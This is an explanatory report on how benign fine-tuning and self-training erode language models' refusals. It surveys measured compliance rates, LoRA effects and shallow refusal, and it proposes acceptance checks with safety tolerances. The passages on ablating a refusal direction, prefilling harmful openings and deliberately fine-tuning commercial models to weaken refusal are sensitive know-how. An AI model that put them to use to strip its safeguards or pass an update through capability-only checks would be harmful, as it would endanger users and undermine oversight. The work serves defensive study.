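# Loss of safety behaviour under benign fine-tuning, and how to check for it before accepting a self-training update

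## Fine-tuning, refusal training and the decision to accept an update

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes an answer by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) defines fine-tuning as further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, tailored dataset. Developers fine-tune a model to make it better at subjects such as medicine or programming, and also to make it refuse certain requests.

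A safety-trained model has been trained to refuse harmful requests and, where it can act through tools such as a web search or a command line, to avoid harmful actions. Benign fine-tuning is further training of such a model on data with no harmful content, such as school mathematics, and with no intent to weaken its safety. It can still weaken refusal. A developer who then tests only the model's mathematics will not notice, so the new version may replace the old one without anyone knowing that it refuses fewer harmful requests.

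### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, including unsafe text, so a model that has only been pretrained may answer a request for malware much as it answers a request for a recipe. Developers then train the model to refuse unsafe requests, usually in two steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers collect prompts, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model to reproduce those answers. Some of the prompts are harmful, and these are paired with refusals. Refusals make up a small part of the training data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, mixed 20,000 ordinary instructions with 1,000 harmful prompts and their refusals. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-scale recipe for a fully open family of models, with similar proportions. The SFT data for its 7-billion-parameter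 reasoning model held about 2.27 million prompts, of which 89,642, or 4 per cent, came from safety datasets.

The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as fine-tuning directly on such pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer complies. The model can generate both answers itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt three times, and the prompt yields a pair if the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer.

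In the Olmo 3 recipe, safety datasets supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts for DPO, about 6 per cent. The reinforcement learning stage that followed used about 105,000 prompts in four categories (instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat), none of which was safety. An ordinary training recipe can therefore end with training on skills, after the model has been trained on refusals.

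Training on a thousand refusals can affect far more than a thousand requests because training on one prompt also shifts the answers to similar prompts. Lu and colleagues estimate that after training on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the change in the probability of $y$ as an answer to another prompt $x'$ is roughly proportional to the similarity between the two prompts, measured using the model's gradients. A refusal learnt on one request for a weapon thus carries over to other requests for weapons. It can also carry over to harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Lu and colleagues give the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which shares its wording with violent requests but is only about stopping a program. To limit over-refusal in its Llama 3 models, Meta added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the refusal data, as its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024)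 describes.

This training produces a set of weights, and any later training can change the ones that produce refusals. Nothing in the file locks them, and it contains no list of forbidden topics that later training must follow. Some products also run a separate classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3, to screen requests and answers. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the classifier, but it can still change the model's own refusals.

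### What the training objective contains

Let the training set consist of $m$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with target answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and let answer $y_i$ have $n_i$ tokens. SFT looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the negative log-probability of the target answers:

$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)
$$

The term inside the sum is the probability the model gives the next correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total.

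Harmful requests affect the loss in this formula only if someone has put them among the $x_i$, with refusals among the $y_i$. If every prompt is a mathematics problem, two models that give the same probabilities to the target solutions have the same loss, even if one refuses every request for malware and the other refuses none. Whether a model still refuses after fine-tuning therefore depends on how the weight changes made to fit the mathematics data happen to affect its responses to harmful requests.

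SFT can adjust all of a model's weights, or it can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, if a weight matrix $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might add to it the product $BA$ of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model computes with $W + BA$, so its refusals can change even though $W$ has not.

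Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), introduced in *Tülu 3* by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), trains a model on answers it writes itself, so it needs no target answers. An automatic checker scores each answer, typically 1 if the mathematical result matches the known one or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The version in *DéjàQ* (2026) subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but the penalty covers only the training prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues dropped it.

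Self-distillation trains a model to match what it would have produced with extra text in its context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher sees a question and a worked demonstration, while the student sees only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The extra text can also be a solution or feedback. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls this text privileged because the model will not normally have it when in use.

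Changing the training method does not add harmful requests to the objective. With either RLVR or self-distillation, a developer would have to add them. RLVR would also need a checker that rewards refusing them, and self-distillation would need a teacher that refuses them.

### One self-training round

A self-training round is one cycle in which a model produces tasks, answers or feedback, and a developer trains the model on them to make a new version.

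A developer has a safety-trained model in service, called the incumbent, which stays in place if the update fails. The developer gives it 5,000 mathematics problems whose final answers are known, and it writes one solution to each. A checking program keeps the 3,100 solutions whose final answers match the known ones and discards the rest. The developer then runs SFT on the kept solutions and their problems, starting from the incumbent's weights. The resulting model is the candidate.

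The developer then tests both versions on 500 problems that were not among the 5,000. The incumbent solves 310 (62 per cent) and the candidate solves 335 (67 per cent), so the developer keeps the candidate. It becomes the incumbent for the next round and writes the next batch of solutions. Further training therefore builds on any change in its behaviour, wanted or not.

The data in this round would pass any content filter, since they are all mathematics and the safety-trained incumbent wrote every solution. But no step could have detected a change in the model's refusals, because the problems, the checker, the loss and the final test all deal with mathematics.

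### Counting harmful answers

To see such a change, the developer has to put harmful requests to both versions and count. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils:

$$
\text{harmful compliance rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests fulfilled}}{\text{harmful requests put to the model}}
$$

Papers report the share of harmful requests that a model complies with as the attack success rate or the harmfulness rate, and Meta calls its closely related measure for Llama 3 the violation rate. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides a workable test set of 330 requests, with 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware and fraud. Each version of the model responds to all 330 under the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's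 request), because a different system prompt can change a model's refusals without any training.

Suppose that the incumbent from the example fulfils 3 of the 330 requests (0.9 per cent) and the candidate fulfils 33 (10 per cent). A single answer changes the rate by 0.3 percentage points. The total does not show how the fulfilled requests are spread across categories. The candidate's 33 could be three in every category, or all 30 requests about malware and three others. That difference matters to someone about to deploy the model, so the counts for each category belong beside the total.

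A judge is a model or program that decides which answers count as fulfilled by labelling each one as a refusal, safe or harmful. Judges use different criteria. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and counted only the fives. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a program that searches for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts an answer without one as a successful attack. If an answer rambles and gives no help but contains no refusal phrase, this program counts it as fulfilled, while a judge that scores harm probably would not. A rate therefore means little unless the judge is named, and the same judge must score both the incumbent and the candidate for their rates to be comparable.

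The harmful compliance rate also has a cheap way to look perfect. A model that refuses everything scores zero on it and is of no use to anyone, which is why Meta measured false refusals of harmless prompts alongside violations. In the invented round, the developer might add 250 harmless requests with alarming wording and count the refusals:

| Measurement | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 310 of 500 (62%) | 335 of 500 (67%) |
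| Harmful requests fulfilled | 3 of 330 (0.9%) | 33 of 330 (10%) |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 250 (8%) | 10 of 250 (4%) |

Apart from the middle row, the table shows two improvements, better mathematics and less over-refusal. The middle row suggests that the drop in over-refusal in the last row may have happened because the candidate refuses all kinds of requests less often.

### The acceptance check

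Developers routinely choose between trained versions of a model even without self-training. Ettinger and colleagues trained their SFT models at several learning rates (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), picked the best checkpoints, or saved versions, using a suite of evaluations, and asked those a series of informal questions before choosing one. A self-training loop repeats this choice many times, perhaps with nobody reading the answers, so the choice needs a written procedure.

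An acceptance check consists of the tests run on a candidate and the rule for accepting or rejecting it based on their results. A capability check is an acceptance check, or part of one, that measures only skill, such as accuracy in mathematics, code or knowledge. The developer in the example ran only a capability check, which correctly found a gain of 5 points but did not measure the 9-point rise in harmful compliance. That rise was a silent safety loss, meaning a fall in safety behaviour that the measurements used to accept an update do not show.

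Whether a developer notices a loss of safety behaviour depends on the check as well as on the model. The 330 requests would have exposed this loss, but they would not expose one in a candidate that still refuses to explain a fraud in conversation yet carries it out when it has a browser. A developer who relied on those requests alone would accept that candidate, believing it was safe.

Comparing each candidate only with the incumbent can miss a gradual loss of safety behaviour. If each round adds one percentage point to the harmful compliance rate, every candidate looks almost as safe as the version before it, but after ten rounds the rate has risen by ten points. Developers can guard against this by also comparing every later candidate with a reference checkpoint, a fixed earlier version that they have tested fully for safety.

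The last part of the decision rule is the tolerance, the largest safety loss that an accepted update may have. The developer sets it before seeing any results, because a 5-point gain in mathematics would make it tempting to accept a loss afterwards. With a tolerance of 2 points on the harmful compliance rate and the original incumbent as the reference checkpoint, the candidate in the table fails by a wide margin. A candidate that fulfilled 8 requests instead of 33 would be 1.5 points above the reference, nominally within the tolerance. With counts this small, however, chance alone could account for much of the difference, and the decision rule has to allow for that.

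The developer in the example had enough data to see that the candidate had improved at mathematics, but no data on refusal. What must a developer measure before keeping a candidate?

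## How much safety is lost after benign fine-tuning

Before testing a candidate's refusals, a developer needs a rough idea of how large a loss to look for, because a small loss takes many more test requests to detect than a large one. Published losses range from zero to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the training data and the training settings.

### The first measurements

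In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models then in wide use, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo without giving them the weights, while Meta had released the weights of Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models had already been through extensive safety training.

The training data were ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 with answers written by Databricks employees. Qi and colleagues also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures, as developers do to make a text model also interpret images.

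They trained all of Llama-2's weights for one epoch, which is a single pass through the data. They followed the official recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128 (the number of examples that training averages over before each change to the weights). For GPT-3.5 Turbo they could choose only the number of epochs and again used one. They then compared each model before and after training on their 330 harmful requests, with the same system prompt both times. The harmful compliance rate rose in every case:

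| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Llama-2 fulfilled 1 of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and 53 afterwards. A model's starting rate differs between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

In all the benign runs, for both models, harmful answers increased more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for requests in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well, or that the cause may lie in the pretraining data, but their experiment does not distinguish between the two.

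They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca with different settings. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cutting the batch size to 64, 32 or 16 generally made the loss of safety worse, possibly because the weight changes became larger and less stable. Training for more epochs did not reliably make it worse, which they think is probably because an overfitted model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests.

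### Losing refusals after 100 examples

Later models have had more safety training, but they can lose their refusals faster than these results suggest. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca. They trained all the weights for five epochs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20, which amounts to only 25 weight updates. They then tested the models on the requests from Qi and colleagues, now called HEx-PHI, using GPT-4o mini as the judge and averaging the results over two random seeds.

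Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama's harmful compliance rate from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent and Qwen's from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent. Using 100 examples from Dolly instead raised Llama's rate to 66.9 per cent and Qwen's to 73.6 per cent, so neither dataset was safer for both models.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether stronger safety training beforehand would help. They gave one version of each model extra refusal training on 256 examples and another version on about 10,000. The harmful prompts for the larger set came from a public safety dataset, and GPT-4o wrote the refusals. Before the benign fine-tuning, neither version fulfilled any of the test requests. The table gives the rates for all the starting models, including those with LoRA and with 5,000 Alpaca examples.

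| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1 + 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1 + 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
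| Qwen2.5 + 256 refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 + 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The extra refusals gave little protection when all the weights were trained on 100 examples. The Llama version with 10,000 extra refusals ended about 16 points below the released Llama, but the version with 256 ended 10 points above it, and both Qwen versions ended above the released Qwen.

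A starting rate of 0 per cent means that the model refused every test request before fine-tuning. It does not show how small a change to the weights would make the model comply again. The 100 benign examples contained no refusals to counteract such a change. Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to the last layers of the network, which turn the model's recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. On their account, the fine-tuned model still recognises the request, but the changed layers no longer produce a refusal. Training on more refusal data beforehand did not remove this fragility.

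Choosing the examples carefully reduced the loss of safety somewhat, but even with the most favourable selection the model fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests. Some researchers hold that a few examples cause the damage, because the weight changes they produce resemble those from harmful data. Guo and colleagues therefore ranked the Alpaca examples by this resemblance and trained Llama on the 100 with the least resemblance. The released model fulfilled 52.7 per cent of harmful requests after this training, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method reduced the rate by less, and for the model with 10,000 extra refusals it gave a higher rate than random choice (70.6 against 63.4 per cent).

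These settings were harsh, however, with a learning rate two and a half times that of the official Llama-2 recipe and much smaller batches. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell by about 14 points after training on 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it was 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A developer would probably have rejected that candidate for its loss of knowledge alone. The results show that refusal can fall far in a few steps, but a developer who trains more gently should expect a smaller drop in refusal.

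### Training with LoRA

The outcome was considerably different with LoRA. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the harmful compliance rate fell from 6.2 to 2.4 per cent for the released Llama-3.1 (from about 20 requests in 330 to about 8) and from 7.3 to 4.5 per cent for Qwen. A developer who ran only this experiment would conclude that benign fine-tuning is harmless or even slightly beneficial.

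Two other results in the table count against that conclusion. Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised the rate for the Llama version with 256 extra refusals from 0 to 24.5 per cent, although that model had looked safer at the start. With 5,000 examples, the released Llama rose to 44.8 per cent, while Qwen rose only to 9.1 per cent. Guo and colleagues infer that LoRA slows the damage at first but doesn't stop it from accumulating as the data grows.

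The run with 5,000 examples should worry a developer more than the runs that trained all the weights. Llama lost only about 3 points on MMLU in that run but fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the problem. That makes it a clearer example of an easily missed safety loss than the run that raised the harmful compliance rate to 75 per cent.

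### Training on mathematics

Alpaca and Dolly teach a model to follow instructions of all kinds, which might interfere with refusing them. Many self-training rounds use mathematics or code, which seem less related to refusal. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (Heimann and Jacob, 2026) carefully measures how much safety is lost after training on mathematics. The paper mainly studies a way to give some words in a training answer more weight than others, but its comparison includes ordinary SFT.

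They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They used LoRA with rank 16 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for one epoch. To see how much the result depended on chance, they repeated the run with five seeds, each with a new sample of problems and new starting values for the LoRA matrices. They tested refusal on 420 harmful prompts from three public test sets and on 350 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

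| Measurement | Before | After ordinary SFT on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 19.8% | 7.3% |
| GSM8K problems solved | 58.2% | 68.4% |

The number of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse rose from about 19 to about 80 out of 420, so its refusal rate fell by 14.5 points. The standard deviation across the five seeds was 1.7 points, so the fall is far too large to be explained by chance variation between training runs. Over the same fine-tuning, the model improved by 10 points on the task.

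Refusals of harmless prompts fell by 12.5 points, almost as much as refusals of harmful ones. The gap between the two refusal rates, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, shrank only from 75.7 to 73.7 points. Most of the change was therefore a general decline in refusals.

The result also depended on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8 per cent of the harmful prompts after training on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, but only 49.6 per cent after training with the same recipe on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Qwen2.5-3B refused fewer harmful prompts than before, even when trained on GSM8K.

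The Qwen result is unlikely to be peculiar to one small model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, though smaller ones than after training on harmful data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) likewise reports that harmful compliance rose in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on GSM8K, on code, and on SST2, a set of short texts labelled as positive or negative. But Llama-3.1-8B became slightly safer when Guo and colleagues trained it with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, so knowing which model was trained and that LoRA was used is not enough to predict the outcome.

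Heimann and Jacob trained on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, whereas in a self-training round the model writes its own. Answers to which a model already assigns high probability may require smaller changes to its weights, so the 14.5-point fall may not be the same under self-training.

### Training on another model's safe answers

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data consist largely of refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this result for three models they were trying to make safer. Safety training concentrates on English, and a harmful request in another language sometimes succeeds where the English version fails. To close this gap, the researchers collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages,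 then trained the three smaller models to reproduce those answers, using LoRA for two epochs.

They then used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers to 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Repeated runs with other seeds confirmed both increases. For Llama-3-8B, the share rose from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, which chance could explain, although the model also gave fewer safe answers and more that GPT-4o marked as invalid.

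Training on safe answers in many languages made Gemma less safe even in languages with plenty of training text, where it had been safest. In Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, which are classed as well-resourced in the test set, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.9 to 16.9 per cent.

This case is not strictly benign fine-tuning, because the prompts were harmful and only the answers were safe. It matters for self-training because a developer may let a model produce its own safety data and assume that more of it can only help. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss of safety to the third of o1-mini's answers that carefully discussed a sensitive subject, giving as much help as seemed safe, instead of plainly refusing. A small model that imitates such answers may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed these answers from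 the training data, the loss shrank or reversed. They also suspect that the student models picked up and magnified weaknesses of o1-mini, which itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of the test prompts.

### How much of the loss comes from poor settings

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the large reported losses. It argues that poor training settings cause much of the loss and that a developer can avoid it without adding safety data.

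One study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with initial settings that gave a harmful compliance rate of 15.96 per cent, similar to what Qi and colleagues had found for this model on Alpaca. It then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (combining the gradients from several batches before updating the weights). Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all tended to reduce the rate, and the best settings cut it to 4.62 per cent.

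A model fine-tuned at a low learning rate can look safe only because it has learnt little. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues trained the runs with lower learning rates for more epochs and scored every model on MT-Bench, a test of how well a model follows instructions. These runs reached scores similar to the others. In one comparison at a reduced learning rate, the harmful compliance rate fell from 15.56 to 8.56 per cent with further epochs, while the MT-Bench score stayed the same or improved. At a high learning rate, the loss of safety appeared early and persisted, which may explain why Qi and colleagues saw little effect from the number of epochs.

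Their second piece of evidence is that the rate varied with the training data. It was 18.46 per cent with Alpaca, but 0 per cent with 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of instructions and answers, and 0.19 per cent with 50,000. The models trained on ORCA also followed instructions slightly better than those trained on similar amounts of Dolly or Alpaca. ORCA resembled safety data more than the other two sets did, but the similarity was so low (0.013 on a scale that runs to 1) that Kim and colleagues doubt it explains the difference.

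Finally, they kept a running average of the weights during training:

$$
\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t
$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ for the average, and $\eta$ for a number between 0 and 1. When $\eta$ is close to 1, the average changes slowly during training and keeps more of the original model. With this method, the harmful compliance rate was about 3 per cent.

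Kim and colleagues make a strong case that settings matter. The results from Guo and colleagues are consistent with this, since their largest safety losses came from a high learning rate and small batches. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also call the safety loss from the usual benign datasets "comparatively modest" in their experiments with Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

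The evidence doesn't show that good settings remove the problem. The figures of 15.96 and 4.62 per cent come from a search for refusal phrases, which can misjudge answers in either direction, and the experiments on settings used only two Llama models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters. Llama-2-7b-Chat fulfilled fewer than 1 per cent of the requests when Qi and colleagues tested it before training. If it started equally low in these experiments, 4.62 per cent is a rise of about 4 points, and an acceptance check with a tolerance of 2 points would reject the model. Good performance on the task also doesn't prove that the settings were safe. The Qwen model that Heimann and Jacob trained on mathematics learnt its task well in a single epoch, but its refusal rate fell by 14.5 points.

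### What size of loss to expect

The experiments used different test sets and judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable, but developers can still use the measured changes in planning.

| Training method and settings | Data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, official settings, one epoch | Alpaca, Dolly or LLaVA-Instruct | Harmful compliance up 12 to 19 points (Llama-2) | Qi and colleagues |
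| All weights, high learning rate, small batches, five epochs | 100 general instructions | Up 56 to 86 points | Guo and colleagues |
| All weights, tuned settings | Dolly | About 5% after training | Kim and colleagues |
| LoRA, five epochs | 100 general instructions | From 4 points down to 25 points up | Guo and colleagues |
| LoRA, five epochs | 5,000 general instructions | Up 2 to 59 points | Guo and colleagues |
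| LoRA, one epoch | 2,000 mathematics problems | Refusals of harmful prompts down 14.5 points (Qwen2.5-3B) | Heimann and Jacob |

For a gentle LoRA run on a few thousand mathematics problems, a developer might plan for a safety loss of up to about 15 points, though there may be none. Training on general instructions calls for more caution than training on mathematics, and a high learning rate calls for more caution than either. The amount of data matters most with LoRA. Training all the weights at a high learning rate did most of the damage with only 100 examples, and using 5,000 did not consistently make it worse.

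The table covers only SFT. There is less evidence for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* claims that this method maintains safety guardrails, but it considers training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Some recipes, including the one for Olmo 3, omit that penalty, so developers using them can't rely on the claim without testing it.

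Little of the published evidence concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time. Most experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also trained three models with 12 to 14 billion, and the share of unsafe answers rose by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13b-chat, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. The increases showed no clear trend with model size. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) includes a plain benign fine-tuning run on GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. Its safety score fell from 99.1 to 65.8 per cent on HEx-PHI and from 85.5 to 22.1 per cent on Sorry-Bench, another set of harmful requests. This larger model was thus no better protected than the small ones, despite its high initial scores.

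The GPT-3.5 Turbo results from 2023 remain among the few measurements of commercial models fine-tuned on ordinary data. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) weakened refusal in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service using only harmless examples. They designed the data for that purpose, so their success rates do not estimate the loss from ordinary training. Guo and colleagues call it an open question whether frontier models are as fragile as the ones they tested. The companies that train frontier models could answer it with their own acceptance checks, but until they publish the results, outside readers have no good basis for assuming that the loss at that scale is smaller or larger.

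## Why refusal breaks before skills do

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much fine-tuning a model on a subject such as mathematics would disturb its refusals if the training moved the weights in a random direction. If refusal depends on $d$ directions in the space of all $n$ weights, where a direction is a particular combination of weight changes, only about $d/n$ of the squared movement would fall in those directions. With 100 such directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 80 million, so refusal should survive.

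Refusal often doesn't survive benign fine-tuning, so the weight changes can't be random with respect to refusal. Researchers disagree about why it is lost. Their explanations partly overlap, but each gives developers something different to test.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1 per cent of its answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When every answer was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent. Instructions rarely follow an apology in ordinary text, so safety training can achieve most of its effect just by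 making the apology likely.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1 per cent of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0 per cent. Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at recovering from such a start. People don't write training answers that begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad start for later training to penalise.

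Benign data can accidentally disturb these openings. Chat models tend to begin helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many datasets go straight to the answer. The model gives the first tokens of these direct answers a low probability, so they produce large gradients and large weight changes, which may also alter the openings of refusals. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on SAMSum, a set of dialogues with summaries, most of the increase in harmful compliance came early, which fits this hypothesis. The rate rose from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent after only 10 weight updates and was 25.5 per cent after more than 600.

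Qi and colleagues then tried to protect the openings by adding a penalty for changing the model's token probabilities, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. After training on SAMSum, the rate was 3.2 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent without the penalty. However, a weak penalty on every token did almost as well, at 3.9 per cent. Extra protection for the first tokens made a clear difference only when the training data were harmful, where it cut the rate from 86.2 to 4.6 per cent. There is therefore strong evidence that refusal is shallow, but weaker evidence that benign fine-tuning breaks it through the first tokens.

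Safety training can also affect tokens later in an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, often with an answer that began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. When an answer was started with 5 harmful tokens, the retrained model gave a harmful answer in 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 42.1 per cent for the original. It also lost less safety in later benign fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training in stages. Its method suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

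Two models can thus refuse ordinary harmful requests equally often but differ in how easily they lose that behaviour. A developer can test for this by supplying the first few words of a compliant answer and checking whether the candidate model still refuses. The explanation also suggests that self-training may do less damage than training on answers from another source, because a model's own answers already open in its usual way, but Qi and colleagues did not test this.

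### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. They did this at several positions and in every layer, and kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal. If $\hat r$ is that vector scaled to length 1, they could remove its contribution from any activation $x$:

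$$
x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x
$$

In 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this one direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. A permanent change to the weights had the same effect as removing the direction. On one test set, this change raised Qwen 7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent. Llama-2 7B's rate rose from 0 to 22.6 per cent with its default system prompt, but reached 79.9 per cent without it.

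Refusal is easy to damage because it depends on so little, but Arditi and colleagues damaged it on purpose. *RefusalGuard* comes closer to showing that training can damage it too. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 10 harmful examples, its activations on harmful prompts moved away from the directions linked to refusal, those directions themselves shifted, and the model complied with harmful requests more often. The experiment leaves open whether benign data have the same effect.

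The idea that refusal depends on a single direction is probably also too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or ability. Yet pushing activations along these different directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

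That shared trade-off fits the mathematics experiment by Heimann and Jacob, in which both kinds of refusal fell together. It also makes a sudden drop in over-refusal a warning sign. Because the directions are separate, one kind of refusal might weaken more than another, so it also makes sense to check each category of request.

### Benign examples that push towards compliance

Some researchers attribute the damage to a few benign examples and call the cause gradient conflict. Training on an example moves the weights in a direction given by its gradient, so a benign example works against the earlier safety training if its gradient resembles that of a harmful example. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson proposed finding such examples by comparing their gradients with those of known harmful data.

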